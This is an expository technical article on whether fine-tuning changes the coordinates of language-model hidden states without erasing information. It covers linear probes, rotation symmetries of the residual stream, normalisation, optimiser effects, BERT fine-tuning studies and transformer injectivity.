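# Representation reparameterisation: whether fine-tuning changes coordinates without erasing information

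## Hidden states, linear probes and post-training

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next fragment across an enormous body of text. Everything after that is post-training. Most of it is fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on narrower data or towards a narrower goal. A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at any point during training, and the base model is the checkpoint at the end of pretraining.

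Representation reparameterisation is the hypothesis that fine-tuning changes the coordinates a network uses to express information without erasing the information itself. Between input and output, a model computes long lists of numbers from which researchers can read properties of the text, such as whether a statement is true. The pattern of numbers that marks such a property can look different after fine-tuning, even if the network still carries the same information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a monitoring tool trained at one checkpoint degrades at another because the two checkpoints may represent the same thing in different coordinates.

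### Hidden states and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of $d$ numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The hidden state $h_\ell(x)$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$, for input $x$. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers.

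Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, Barez and colleagues write this as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

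where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. Apply the formula layer by layer and the hidden state turns out to be the token's initial vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. This running sum is the residual stream, the usual place to read hidden states.

### Directions and bases

A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1 in the space of hidden states. The projection $v^\top h$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in $v$ and a hidden state $h$, and it measures how far $h$ lies along $v$. Much research on hidden states assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, so that the projection measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard this assumption as a useful approximation and list counterexamples, including features spread across several interacting subspaces.

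A basis is a set of $d$ independent directions that serve as axes. The numbers in a hidden state are its coordinates along those axes, and a different choice of axes gives different numbers for the same vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that nothing in the design of the residual stream makes one set of axes special. Every layer takes its input through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and returns its output through a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. Choose any rotation $R$, for which $R^\top R$ is the identity. Replace each hidden state $h$ by $Rh$, each $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$ and each $W_{\text{out}}$ by $RW_{\text{out}}$. A layer now receives

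$$W_{\text{in}}R^\top R h = W_{\text{in}}h,$$

exactly what it received before. The model's outputs stay the same while the individual numbers in its hidden states change. (Layer normalisation complicates the algebra a little, but most of it folds into the neighbouring matrices.)

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that individual coordinates have special significance in trained models despite this symmetry. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that normalises its updates one dimension at a time. The symmetry also gives no reason to expect fine-tuning to rotate representations. A rotation that leaves every output unchanged also leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss has no slope in that direction. Reparameterisation is mathematically possible, but experiments are needed to determine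 whether it happens.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

To find out whether a property is readable from hidden states, a researcher collects labelled inputs, runs them through the model with its weights frozen, and saves the hidden state at one layer and one token position, often the last. She then fits a simple classifier to the saved vectors. The most common kind, according to *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024), has the form

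$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $w$ holds one weight per coordinate, $b$ is an offset and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing the $w$ and $b$ that give the correct labels the highest probability. This is a linear probe.

Only a probe's score on examples it wasn't trained on counts, because with 1,024 numbers per hidden state, a linear classifier can almost always separate 400 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) takes the usual precaution of fitting the probe on one part of the data and choosing between versions of it on another. Even a good score on held-out data doesn't show which property the probe detects. If all the true statements are longer than the false ones, a probe trained to detect truth may be detecting length instead.

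The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. With 200 examples of each class there are 40,000 such pairs, and if the positive example scores higher in 38,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it is 1 whenever every positive example scores above every negative one, regardless of the size of the gap between the classes.

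With two checkpoints, a researcher can use either a refitted probe or a frozen one. She trains a refitted probe on the checkpoint under test, and its performance is the property's decodability there. She trains a frozen probe on an earlier checkpoint and applies it unchanged, so only this probe depends on the direction learned earlier still predicting the property.

A probe also yields a separating direction, a vector along which the two classes differ: its weights, scaled to length 1, $\hat{w} = w/\lVert w\rVert$. The other common recipe needs no fitting. It subtracts the average hidden state of the negative examples from that of the positive ones:

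$$d = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if each positive example has a matched negative partner, subtracting their hidden states cancels whatever the two share.

The difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose truth lies along one direction, and a second feature, which varies independently of truth in the data, lies at an acute angle to it. The difference of means still points along truth, but logistic regression tilts its weights away from the second feature because that separates the examples by a wider margin. Correcting the mean difference to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, where $\Sigma$ describes how the examples scatter around their class means, makes a similar adjustment. In their experiments on LLaMA-2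 models, the uncorrected mean difference classified about as well as the alternatives and had more influence on the model's output when they intervened along it.

Two methods of finding a direction can give very different answers on the same model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of whether models follow the system prompt or the user when the two conflict, compared the mean-difference direction with the logistic-regression direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The absolute cosine averaged 0.069 across layers, although both directions separated the classes cleanly. A low cosine between a direction from before fine-tuning and one from after it therefore means little unless the same method produced both. Even then, some of the gap may arise because many directions work and the same method can arrive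 at different ones.

### Methods of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. It uses the same objective as pretraining, raising the probability of each next token, but usually counts only the answer's tokens in the loss.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model.

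Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs. The model produces several answers to a prompt, and each gets a reward, such as 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. The student may train on text the teacher generated or on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. It usually starts from its own base model, so its hidden states develop from that model's hidden states rather than the teacher's.

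Reinforcement learning often includes a reference anchor, a penalty that keeps the trained model $\pi$ close to its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training maximises the reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The KL divergence is the log-ratio of an answer's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, averaged over the trained model's own answers. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point, and a $\beta$ of zero removes the penalty.

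All of these objectives, including the anchor, are defined on the model's outputs in their standard forms. Two models that differ by the rotation described above have a KL divergence of zero, no matter how much their hidden states differ numerically.

### The BERT studies of 2020 and 2021

The suspicion that fine-tuning rearranges the information in a network without erasing it is older than today's chat models. Early evidence came from BERT, a model that Google trained to fill in missing words and released in 2018. Users adapted BERT to a task by adding an output layer and training on labelled examples, but it was unclear how much of its general knowledge of language survived.

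In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned separate copies of the 12-layer BERT on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), and identifying the grammatical links between words (dependency parsing). They then trained new probes for eight linguistic properties, from parts of speech to coreference. These probes were shallow neural networks and not strictly linear.

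Most scores fell by between 0.5 and 2 points of F1, a measure of accuracy that runs to 100. The largest loss was 2.9 points, for semantic roles after training on SQuAD, while the parsing model gained 4.35 points on identifying phrases. Probes on a BERT with random weights scored between 6 and 41 points lower than probes on the original. Merchant and colleagues fairly conclude that there was "no catastrophic forgetting", but it would be wrong to claim that there was no forgetting at all, since several losses were larger than the differences of about 0.7 points between repeated fine-tuning runs.

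To see where the network had changed, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which computes the cosine between every pair of 5,000 token hidden states within each model and correlates the two resulting tables. For MNLI, the second-to-last layer still scored 0.84 against the original BERT. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged, while the parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. A rotation preserves these cosines, so the low scores near the top must reflect more than a rotation. The high scores lower down are compatible with either a rotation or no change.

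Two ablations, experiments that disable part of the system, linked these changes to performance. When Merchant and colleagues froze the lower layers during fine-tuning, MNLI accuracy held up until they froze the last two layers as well. When they removed the upper layers instead, three layers were enough for comparable accuracy on MNLI and five on SQuAD. Parsing needed more of the network in both experiments. They also cited earlier work in which fine-tuned models relied on shallow cues instead of syntax. Their probes still detected syntactic information, so a model can evidently keep information that it barely uses in its decisions.

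In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) studied the geometry of hidden states in five BERT models of 2 to 12 layers, using five labelling tasks. They grouped the hidden states into clusters that each held a single label and measured the gaps between clusters. Fine-tuning widened the gaps even where a linear boundary already separated the labels. The clusters moved in different directions and by different distances, which rules out a uniform stretching of the whole space.

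Fine-tuning partly preserved the arrangement of the labels. For each layer of the 12-layer model, Zhou and Srikumar correlated the distances between labels before and after fine-tuning, and the correlation exceeded 0.5 even in layers near the top. They concluded that fine-tuning largely preserves the labels' relative positions. That is a generous reading for any layer with a correlation near 0.5, which accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the distances.

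One of their experiments shows that fine-tuning can lower probe accuracy, depending on which distinctions the new task rewards. The probe predicted the function of prepositions, a task with 40 labels. Its accuracy was 87.75% on untuned BERT and 88.53% after fine-tuning on the related task of preposition roles. Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, which puts all prepositions under one label, moved each of the 40 labels closer to its nearest neighbour and cut accuracy to 83.24%.

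### A direction that moves

Both BERT studies relied on fresh probes and on measures of distance or similarity that a rotation cannot affect. They therefore provide much evidence about whether information survived, but little about whether an old separating direction would still find it. Suppose two classes of hidden states in a plane are centred at $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$. Rotating the plane by 90 degrees moves the centres to $(0,3)$ and $(0,-3)$. They are still 6 apart, and a refitted probe does exactly as well as before, but the new separating direction is at right angles to the old one. Both centres project to zero along the old direction, so a frozen probe can no longer tell the classes apart by their means.

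Trained networks produce less tidy versions of this, and *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) described one of them as consistent with "representation reparameterization". When a direction has moved and a refitted probe still predicts the property, post-training may have changed the coordinates and kept the information. It may instead have erased the information and left the probe another cue that correlates with the labels. It may also have routed the information away from the model's decision, reduced its share of the variation in the hidden states, or kept a fixed set of features and changed how the model uses them.

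## What the reparameterisation hypothesis claims

Fix a layer and a token position. Write $h_{\text{old}}(x)$ for the hidden state there before fine-tuning, given input $x$, and $h_{\text{new}}(x)$ for the hidden state afterwards. The reparameterisation hypothesis relates the two by

$$h_{\text{new}}(x) = G\,h_{\text{old}}(x) + b,$$

where $G$ is a $d \times d$ matrix with an inverse and $b$ is a fixed vector. The same $G$ and $b$ have to serve every input. Anyone who knows them can recover the old state as $h_{\text{old}} = G^{-1}(h_{\text{new}} - b)$, so the new state contains everything the old one did.

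The informal statement that fine-tuning "moved the information without erasing it" could mean this equation, or something weaker, or something a good deal stronger. There are four versions:

1. *Readability.* For a given property, some linear probe reads it from $h_{\text{new}}$ about as well as the best linear probe read it from $h_{\text{old}}$.
2. *Affine map.* One pair $G, b$ satisfies the equation for all inputs.
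3. *Rotation.* The equation holds and $G$ is a rotation, so $G^\top G = I$. (This condition also admits reflections, which change nothing below.)
4. *Compensation.* The equation holds and the later layers undo the map, so the model's outputs stay as they were. If $g_{\text{old}}$ stands for everything the old model does with the hidden states from this layer onwards, then $g_{\text{new}}(h) = g_{\text{old}}(G^{-1}(h - b))$.

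### What follows from what

A rotation is one kind of affine map, and an affine map guarantees readability for every property that a linear probe could read before. Take an old probe with weights $w$ and offset $c$, and substitute the recovered old state into it:

$$w^\top h_{\text{old}} + c = (G^{-\top}w)^\top h_{\text{new}} + (c - w^\top G^{-1}b).$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the new states, with weights $G^{-\top}w$ and a corrected offset. It gives every input the same score as before. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) require any family of probes to contain the version of each of its members transported to the new coordinates. Otherwise, a property could look accessible in one coordinate system and inaccessible in another.

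Readability doesn't imply an affine map, since a model could keep truth perfectly readable while scrambling everything else in the state. The implication holds only if all $d$ coordinates are readable. Suppose that $d$ regression probes each recover a different old coordinate exactly from the new state. Together, they express the old state as an affine function of the new one. If the old states fill all $d$ dimensions, this function is invertible, and its inverse is the map in the hypothesis. One successful probe therefore provides at most $1/d$ of the evidence needed for an affine map.

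The definition of compensation includes the affine map, but in principle $G$ doesn't have to be a rotation. A rotation can also occur without compensation. For example, fine-tuning could rotate the states at layer 10 without changing layer 11, which would then respond to the wrong directions.

Even if we know only that fine-tuning left the outputs unchanged, we can establish an affine map between the old and new hidden states at the last layer. A language model computes a score for each token by multiplying its final hidden state by a readout matrix $\Lambda$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. Lee and Kondor prove that if two models give identical scores on all inputs, both readout matrices have full rank $d$, and the final states of one model span all $d$ dimensions, then an invertible linear map relates the two sets of final states. Because the readouts have full rank, we can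 solve $\Lambda_{\text{new}}h_{\text{new}} = \Lambda_{\text{old}}h_{\text{old}}$ for $h_{\text{new}}$ as a matrix times $h_{\text{old}}$, and by symmetry the other way round. If the readouts have bias terms, the map also includes a constant shift. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, in which nearly equal outputs imply nearly linear alignment, with an error that depends on how well-conditioned the readout is.

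This guarantee does not extend to earlier layers. Two models could reach the same answer through different intermediate steps, or one could carry extra information in its middle layers that never reaches the output.

### What would refute each claim

The readability claim is false for a property if a probe refitted to the fine-tuned model, with ample data, scores well below the base model's probe. This test leaves open which kinds of probe should count. The failure of a frozen probe, which is trained on the base model and applied to the fine-tuned model without refitting, does not refute any of the four claims, because they all allow the direction that encodes the property to change.

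The affine claim is false if the best available affine map poorly predicts the new states of inputs it was not fitted to. Testing on separate inputs is necessary because an affine map in $d$ dimensions can carry $d+1$ points in general position to any $d+1$ targets. With hidden states of 1,024 numbers, a map fitted to 1,000 inputs will typically fit them perfectly whatever fine-tuning did. Affine maps also preserve midpoints, so the claim implies that if one input's old state lay halfway between two others, its new state lies halfway between theirs.

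Any change in the distances between states refutes the claim that fine-tuning is a pure rotation. Merchant and colleagues found low similarity scores in the upper layers of fine-tuned BERT, which is evidence against a pure rotation in those layers. The compensation claim is the easiest to refute, because a single prompt with different output probabilities is enough.

No real pair of checkpoints will satisfy any of the three equations exactly, so it is useful to measure how much of the movement in the hidden states a map accounts for and what it leaves unexplained. It also matters how far $G$ is from the identity matrix. If fine-tuning barely moves the hidden states, then $G = I$ and $b = 0$ fit well, and the equation approximately holds without any change of coordinates.

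### A two-dimensional example

Let hidden states have two coordinates, and let the old probe have weights $(1,0)$, so that it returns the first coordinate. For the state $(2,1)$ it returns 2. Now rotate the plane by 90 degrees:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The old probe returns $-1$. The compensated weights are $G^{-\top}(1,0)^\top = (0,1)^\top$, and they return 2 again. For a rotation, $G^{-\top}$ equals $G$, so the weights rotate with the states. On every input, the old probe now returns the old second coordinate with its sign flipped, rather than a noisy copy of the first. That second coordinate may have nothing to do with the property the probe was trained to detect.

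A second example is $G = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$, which leaves the first coordinate unchanged and divides the second by 10. The state $(2,1)$ becomes $(2, 0.1)$. The probe $(1,0)$ still returns 2 and needs no correction. The probe $(0,1)$ now returns 0.1 instead of 1, and its compensated weights are $(0,10)$. If the two coordinates began with equal variance, the second one's share of the total variance falls from a half to about 1% (0.01 out of 1.01), but it remains exactly as readable as before. Even the frozen probe $(0,1)$ keeps its AUROC because the scores stay in the same order, though a threshold set before fine-tuning would now be wrong.

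A stretch, unlike a rotation, can also change the angle between a difference of class means and a probe's weight vector. Differences between states transform by $G$, while probe weights transform by $G^{-\top}$. Suppose the difference of means and the probe's weights are both $(1,1)$. After the stretch, the difference of means is $(1, 0.1)$ and the weights are $(1, 10)$. Their cosine falls from 1 to 0.20, even though the stretch is invertible and loses no information. So a wide angle between a mean-difference direction and a logistic-regression direction, like the one in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, can come from unequal scaling alone.

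### Why variance says little about information

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) state the general fact behind this example as a proposition in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, a study of what happens to information that a post-training reward ignores. The first part of a network, up to some layer, computes the hidden state $h$, and the rest turns it into an output, $y = g(h)$. The covariance matrix of the hidden states, $\Sigma$, records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. For any invertible $G$, we can build a second network that computes $Gh$ and then applies $g \circ G^{-1}$, which undoes $G$ before applying $g$.

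According to the proposition, the second network computes the same function as the first. It gets the same score on every probe-based measure of information if the family of probes is closed under $G$. It also responds identically to interchange interventions, which overwrite part of a hidden state with the corresponding part of the hidden state for another input. But its covariance, $G\Sigma G^\top$, can be any covariance matrix of the same rank as $\Sigma$.

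The proof takes a line or two for each part:

- *Function.* $g(G^{-1}(Gh)) = g(h)$.
- *Probes.* A probe $f$ on $h$ and the probe $f \circ G^{-1}$ on $Gh$ make the same predictions. If the family contains both, the best score it can reach is the same on both networks.
- *Interventions.* Swapping the part of $h$ that lies in a subspace $S$ corresponds to swapping the part of $Gh$ that lies in $GS$, with the complementary subspace carried along by $G$ as well. The output is the same.
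- *Covariance.* Write $\Sigma = LL^\top$ and the desired covariance as $\Sigma' = L'L'^\top$, where $L$ and $L'$ have the same number of independent columns. Some invertible $G$ carries the columns of $L$ to those of $L'$. Then $G\Sigma G^\top = (GL)(GL)^\top = L'L'^\top = \Sigma'$.

A drop in a property's share of the variance, or in effective rank (a common summary of how many directions the variance spreads over), is therefore no evidence that the information has gone. Li and colleagues checked this on trained networks by shrinking some directions tenfold and compensating at the readout. Probe scores and the effects of interventions were unchanged to numerical precision.

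The proposition places no restrictions on the second network, so $g \circ G^{-1}$ need not be a transformer. Fine-tuning, however, can only produce transformers with the same architecture as the original.

### Normalisation and the exact symmetries

In a real transformer, normalisation rules out most choices of $G$. Before a layer uses the hidden state, the network rescales it. The simplest scheme, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which is proportional to its length, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains are easy to deal with because, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, they can be folded into the weight matrix that follows. The division is harder because the divisor depends on the input.

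A rotation gets through it unharmed. Leaving constants aside, write $N(h) = h/\lVert h\rVert$. Rotations preserve length, so

$$N(Rh) = \frac{Rh}{\lVert Rh\rVert} = R\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert} = R\,N(h).$$

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to compress language models. The method rotates a network until its least important directions line up with individual coordinates, then deletes those coordinates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had made the rotation argument for the bare residual stream. The theorem in *SliceGPT* extends it to a complete network by also rotating the token embeddings and output biases, and undoing the rotation in the final readout. The method cut up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B and kept 99% of its performance on standard tasks.

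A stretch fails the same test. The states $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ have equal lengths, but after $G = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$ their lengths are about 2.00 and 1.02. If the next layer undoes $G$, it receives the first state at 1.1 times its correct size and the second at 2.2 times. A fixed weight matrix can correct this for every input only if the ratio $\lVert Gh\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$ is the same for every $h$, which is true only when $G$ is a rotation combined with a uniform scale.

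Li and colleagues accordingly remark that within one architecture, normalisation leaves only rotations as exact symmetries. Strictly, uniform scaling is an exact symmetry too. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm, shows that multiplying the input by a constant does not change the output, so a network using RMSNorm could double every hidden state and behave as before. Adding a constant vector does change the output, so an exact symmetry of such a network has $b = 0$.

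The older scheme, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction of the all-ones vector. A rotation that moves this direction is no longer an exact symmetry. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the subtraction into the preceding weight matrices, which turns the network into an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

An exact compensated rotation must also be the same at every layer, because every layer adds its output to the same running sum, and the vectors in that sum have to share one coordinate system. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a different rotation at each layer, because the important directions differed between layers, so they had to insert an extra matrix, $Q_{\ell-1}^\top Q_\ell$, into the connection that carries the sum forward. Ordinary transformers have no such matrix. A researcher could therefore test the hypothesis by estimating the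 rotation at layer 5 and again at layer 20. If fine-tuning produced an exact compensated rotation, the two estimates should match.

The next layer can still compensate approximately for a stretch. If a direction accounts for 1% of a state's squared length, removing it altogether changes the length by half a percent, so the next layer's weights can make up for a tenfold shrinkage along that direction almost perfectly. Many of the properties that researchers probe for may well lie along such small directions.

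### Fine-tuning changes behaviour

Exact compensation would make the fine-tuned model the same function as the base model, so both would answer every prompt with the same probabilities. Developers fine-tune models to change their answers, so compensation cannot fully account for the effects of any fine-tuning run that worked.

A defender of the hypothesis can instead claim a partial version, in which fine-tuning has changed the model's behaviour on the training task, and for everything else the later layers have adjusted to a change of coordinates. This is reasonable, and the approximate theorem of Lee and Kondor offers it some support, because a model whose outputs have hardly changed must have final states that are close to a linear image of the old ones. But the theorem does not show whether the linear map differs from the identity.

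Sometimes it can't differ. In the exact theorem the two readout matrices are related by $\Lambda_{\text{new}} = \Lambda_{\text{old}}A^\top$, and the same matrix $A$ determines how the final states move. If fine-tuning leaves the readout matrix frozen, then $A$ is the identity and the final states cannot move without changing some score. Frozen weights of this kind are common. LoRA, a popular low-cost method of fine-tuning, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction $BA$ to selected matrices, often only those inside the attention and MLP blocks. (This $A$ is one of the two factors of the correction and has nothing to do with the theorem's.)

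Frozen token embeddings restrict rotations in the same way as a frozen readout. If the embeddings span the whole space, the identity is the only rotation that leaves them all in place. The middle layers could still use their own coordinates, but one layer would have to convert the running sum into those coordinates and a later layer would have to convert it back. To convert a state $h$, a layer must add $(R - I)h$ to it. The layer can do this approximately at best, because it receives $h$ only after normalisation has removed its length. An exact compensated rotation is therefore impossible in a LoRA run with frozen embeddings and readout, and an approximate one would use some of the small correction's capacity that could otherwise go towards the task.

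### A flat loss gives no push

The other argument against the strong form concerns training itself. Even where a rotation is possible, something has to bring it about. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, worked out what symmetries imply for the path that weights take during training. Let $\psi(\theta, \alpha)$ be the weights $\theta$ after a transformation of size $\alpha$, with $\alpha = 0$ for no change, and suppose that the loss is the same for every $\alpha$. Differentiating $\mathcal{L}(\psi(\theta,\alpha)) = \mathcal{L}(\theta)$ with respect to $\alpha$ at zero gives

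$$\left\langle \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta),\ \frac{\partial\psi}{\partial\alpha}\Big|_{\alpha=0} \right\rangle = 0.$$

The gradient is at right angles to the direction in which the symmetry moves the weights. Kunin and colleagues applied this to shifts and rescalings of weights and confirmed their predictions on VGG-16, an image classifier. The same relation holds for any smooth symmetry, including the rotation of a residual stream.

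Training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time, which adds noise. The loss on each batch has the same symmetry as the loss on the full dataset, so each batch's gradient is also perpendicular to the symmetry direction. Kunin and colleagues conclude that the noise has no component in that direction and can move the weights along it only in combination with the finite size of the training steps.

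Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, doesn't rotate them either. Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so it changes neither the decay penalty nor the loss. For the residual stream, this holds once the normalisation gains are folded into the weights. Weight decay does affect the overall scale of the weights. Finite steps do too, because a step at right angles to a weight vector always makes the vector longer, by Pythagoras's theorem.

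The remaining factor is the optimiser. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of the size of that coordinate's gradients, so its path depends on the choice of axes. For example, suppose the loss increases with distance from the origin and depends on nothing else, which makes it symmetric under rotation. From the point $(3,1)$, gradient descent moves straight towards the origin. Adam's first step changes both coordinates by the same amount, so a step size of 0.5 takes it to $(2.5, 0.5)$. This reduces the angle to the horizontal axis from 18 degrees to 11, even though the loss doesn't depend on the angle.

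Singh tested for this effect by training two copies of a small transformer on modular addition, with the same data in the same order. Before training, he rotated the query and key matrices inside each attention head of one copy in a way that cancels out, so both copies started out computing the same function. Under plain gradient descent, they kept matching to within rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, by four orders of magnitude more than a copy with a tiny perturbation did. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. A rotation leaves that product unchanged, so the two copies had ended up with different attention computations rather than the same computation in different coordinates.

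Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam favours particular axes in the residual stream, having ruled out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision as the cause. Later work supports this. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* replaced Adam with plain gradient descent in a model of 12 million parameters, and the special coordinates didn't appear. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its running estimates in a rotated coordinate system, and the unusually large coordinates almost disappeared.

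In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models, including Qwen3-0.6B. They matched each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small difference that had the same sign in all 12 pairs. The best rotation they could find gave a higher correlation than the models' own axes, so those axes are only partly special. If fine-tuning randomly rotated a model's residual stream, this slight agreement with other models should shrink.

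So Adam can move weights along directions in which the loss is flat, but one of Singh's results suggests that it doesn't move them far during fine-tuning. Averaging the weights of his separated twins damaged performance when he had trained them from scratch on text, even after he rotated one to match the other as well as possible. Averaging copies that he had fine-tuned from the public weights of GPT-2 small did not. This test concerned rotations inside attention heads, so it is only indirect evidence about the residual stream.

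The gradient argument also has a gap, because steps that are each perpendicular to a symmetry can still add up to a rotation, much as a falling cat can turn over with zero angular momentum. More importantly, the argument applies only to coordinate changes that leave the loss exactly unchanged. Fine-tuning can also move a separating direction because doing so helps with the new task, and the later layers can adjust at the same time. The loss would then drive the movement directly, and the old information might well remain readable, but the new model would compute a different function from the old one.

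## What it means for information to be preserved

If a refitted probe scores as well after fine-tuning as it did before, a linear classifier can still find the property. People who say that fine-tuning preserved the information might mean this, or something much weaker or somewhat stronger.

| Meaning | What has to survive | Changes of coordinates that leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon information | The statistical dependence between hidden state and property | Any invertible map |
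| Recoverability by any decoder | Some function, however complicated, that computes the property from the hidden state | Any invertible map |
| Usable information | The best score within a chosen family of probes | Maps that the family can compensate for; for linear probes, any invertible affine map |
| Ease of recovery | The small number of examples or training steps that a new probe needs | Rotations, if the fitting method favours no axes |

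### Shannon information and unlimited decoders

Let $Y$ be the property, such as whether a statement is true. Its entropy $\mathcal{H}(Y)$ is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the hidden state $h$, which is 1 bit if half of the statements are true. The mutual information $I(h;Y) = \mathcal{H}(Y) - \mathcal{H}(Y \mid h)$ is the average amount by which knowing $h$ reduces that uncertainty. Computation cannot increase it: $I(t(h);Y) \le I(h;Y)$ for any function $t$. This is the data processing inequality. If fine-tuning applies an invertible map $\varphi$, linear or not, we can use the inequality once for $\varphi$ and once for its inverse:

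$$I(\varphi(h);Y) \;\le\; I(h;Y) \;=\; I(\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(h));Y) \;\le\; I(\varphi(h);Y).$$

Both ends are the same quantity, so the map has changed nothing.

Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, defines a property as recoverable if there is a decoder $c$ for which $c(h(x))$ is the best possible answer for almost every input $x$. An invertible map $\varphi$ can't affect this either, since $c \circ \varphi^{-1}$ gives the same answers from the new states. But the best answer depends on how we score answers. Suppose $Y$ is true with probability 0.55 for one input and 0.95 for another. If both inputs have the same hidden state, a decoder can still name the likelier class for each, which is all that accuracy requires. But it can no longer report the two probabilities, so merging the inputs has destroyed some mutual information while leaving the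 likelier class recoverable. When the prompt fully determines $Y$, this difference disappears, and perfect recovery is possible exactly when $I(h;Y) = \mathcal{H}(Y)$.

### Transformers almost never merge two prompts

If no two prompts share a hidden state, the state identifies the prompt, and an unlimited decoder can work out anything the prompt determines. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that this is normally true of transformers. For two different prompts, let $D(\theta)$ be the squared distance between their final hidden states at the last token, as a function of the model's weights $\theta$. The components of a transformer are smooth enough (technically, real-analytic) that $D$ is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. Some choice of weights makes the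 last token attend to the first place where the prompts differ, so $D$ isn't zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different hidden states with probability one. This remains true after any finite number of training steps, because gradient descent can stretch and bend regions of weight space but can't flatten a region with volume into a set without any.

The theorem covers plain gradient descent, on the full dataset or on small batches, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam. An engineer can force a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that attention, normalisation and the MLPs can each map different vectors to the same output, so "invertible" here means that a transformer is one-to-one on actual language inputs, not on arbitrary vectors.

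The experiments are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last, against a collision threshold of one millionth. Rounding the weights to four bits caused no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found that rounding the hidden states to four bits did cause some, mostly in deeper layers, because the rounding sends nearby vectors to the same value.

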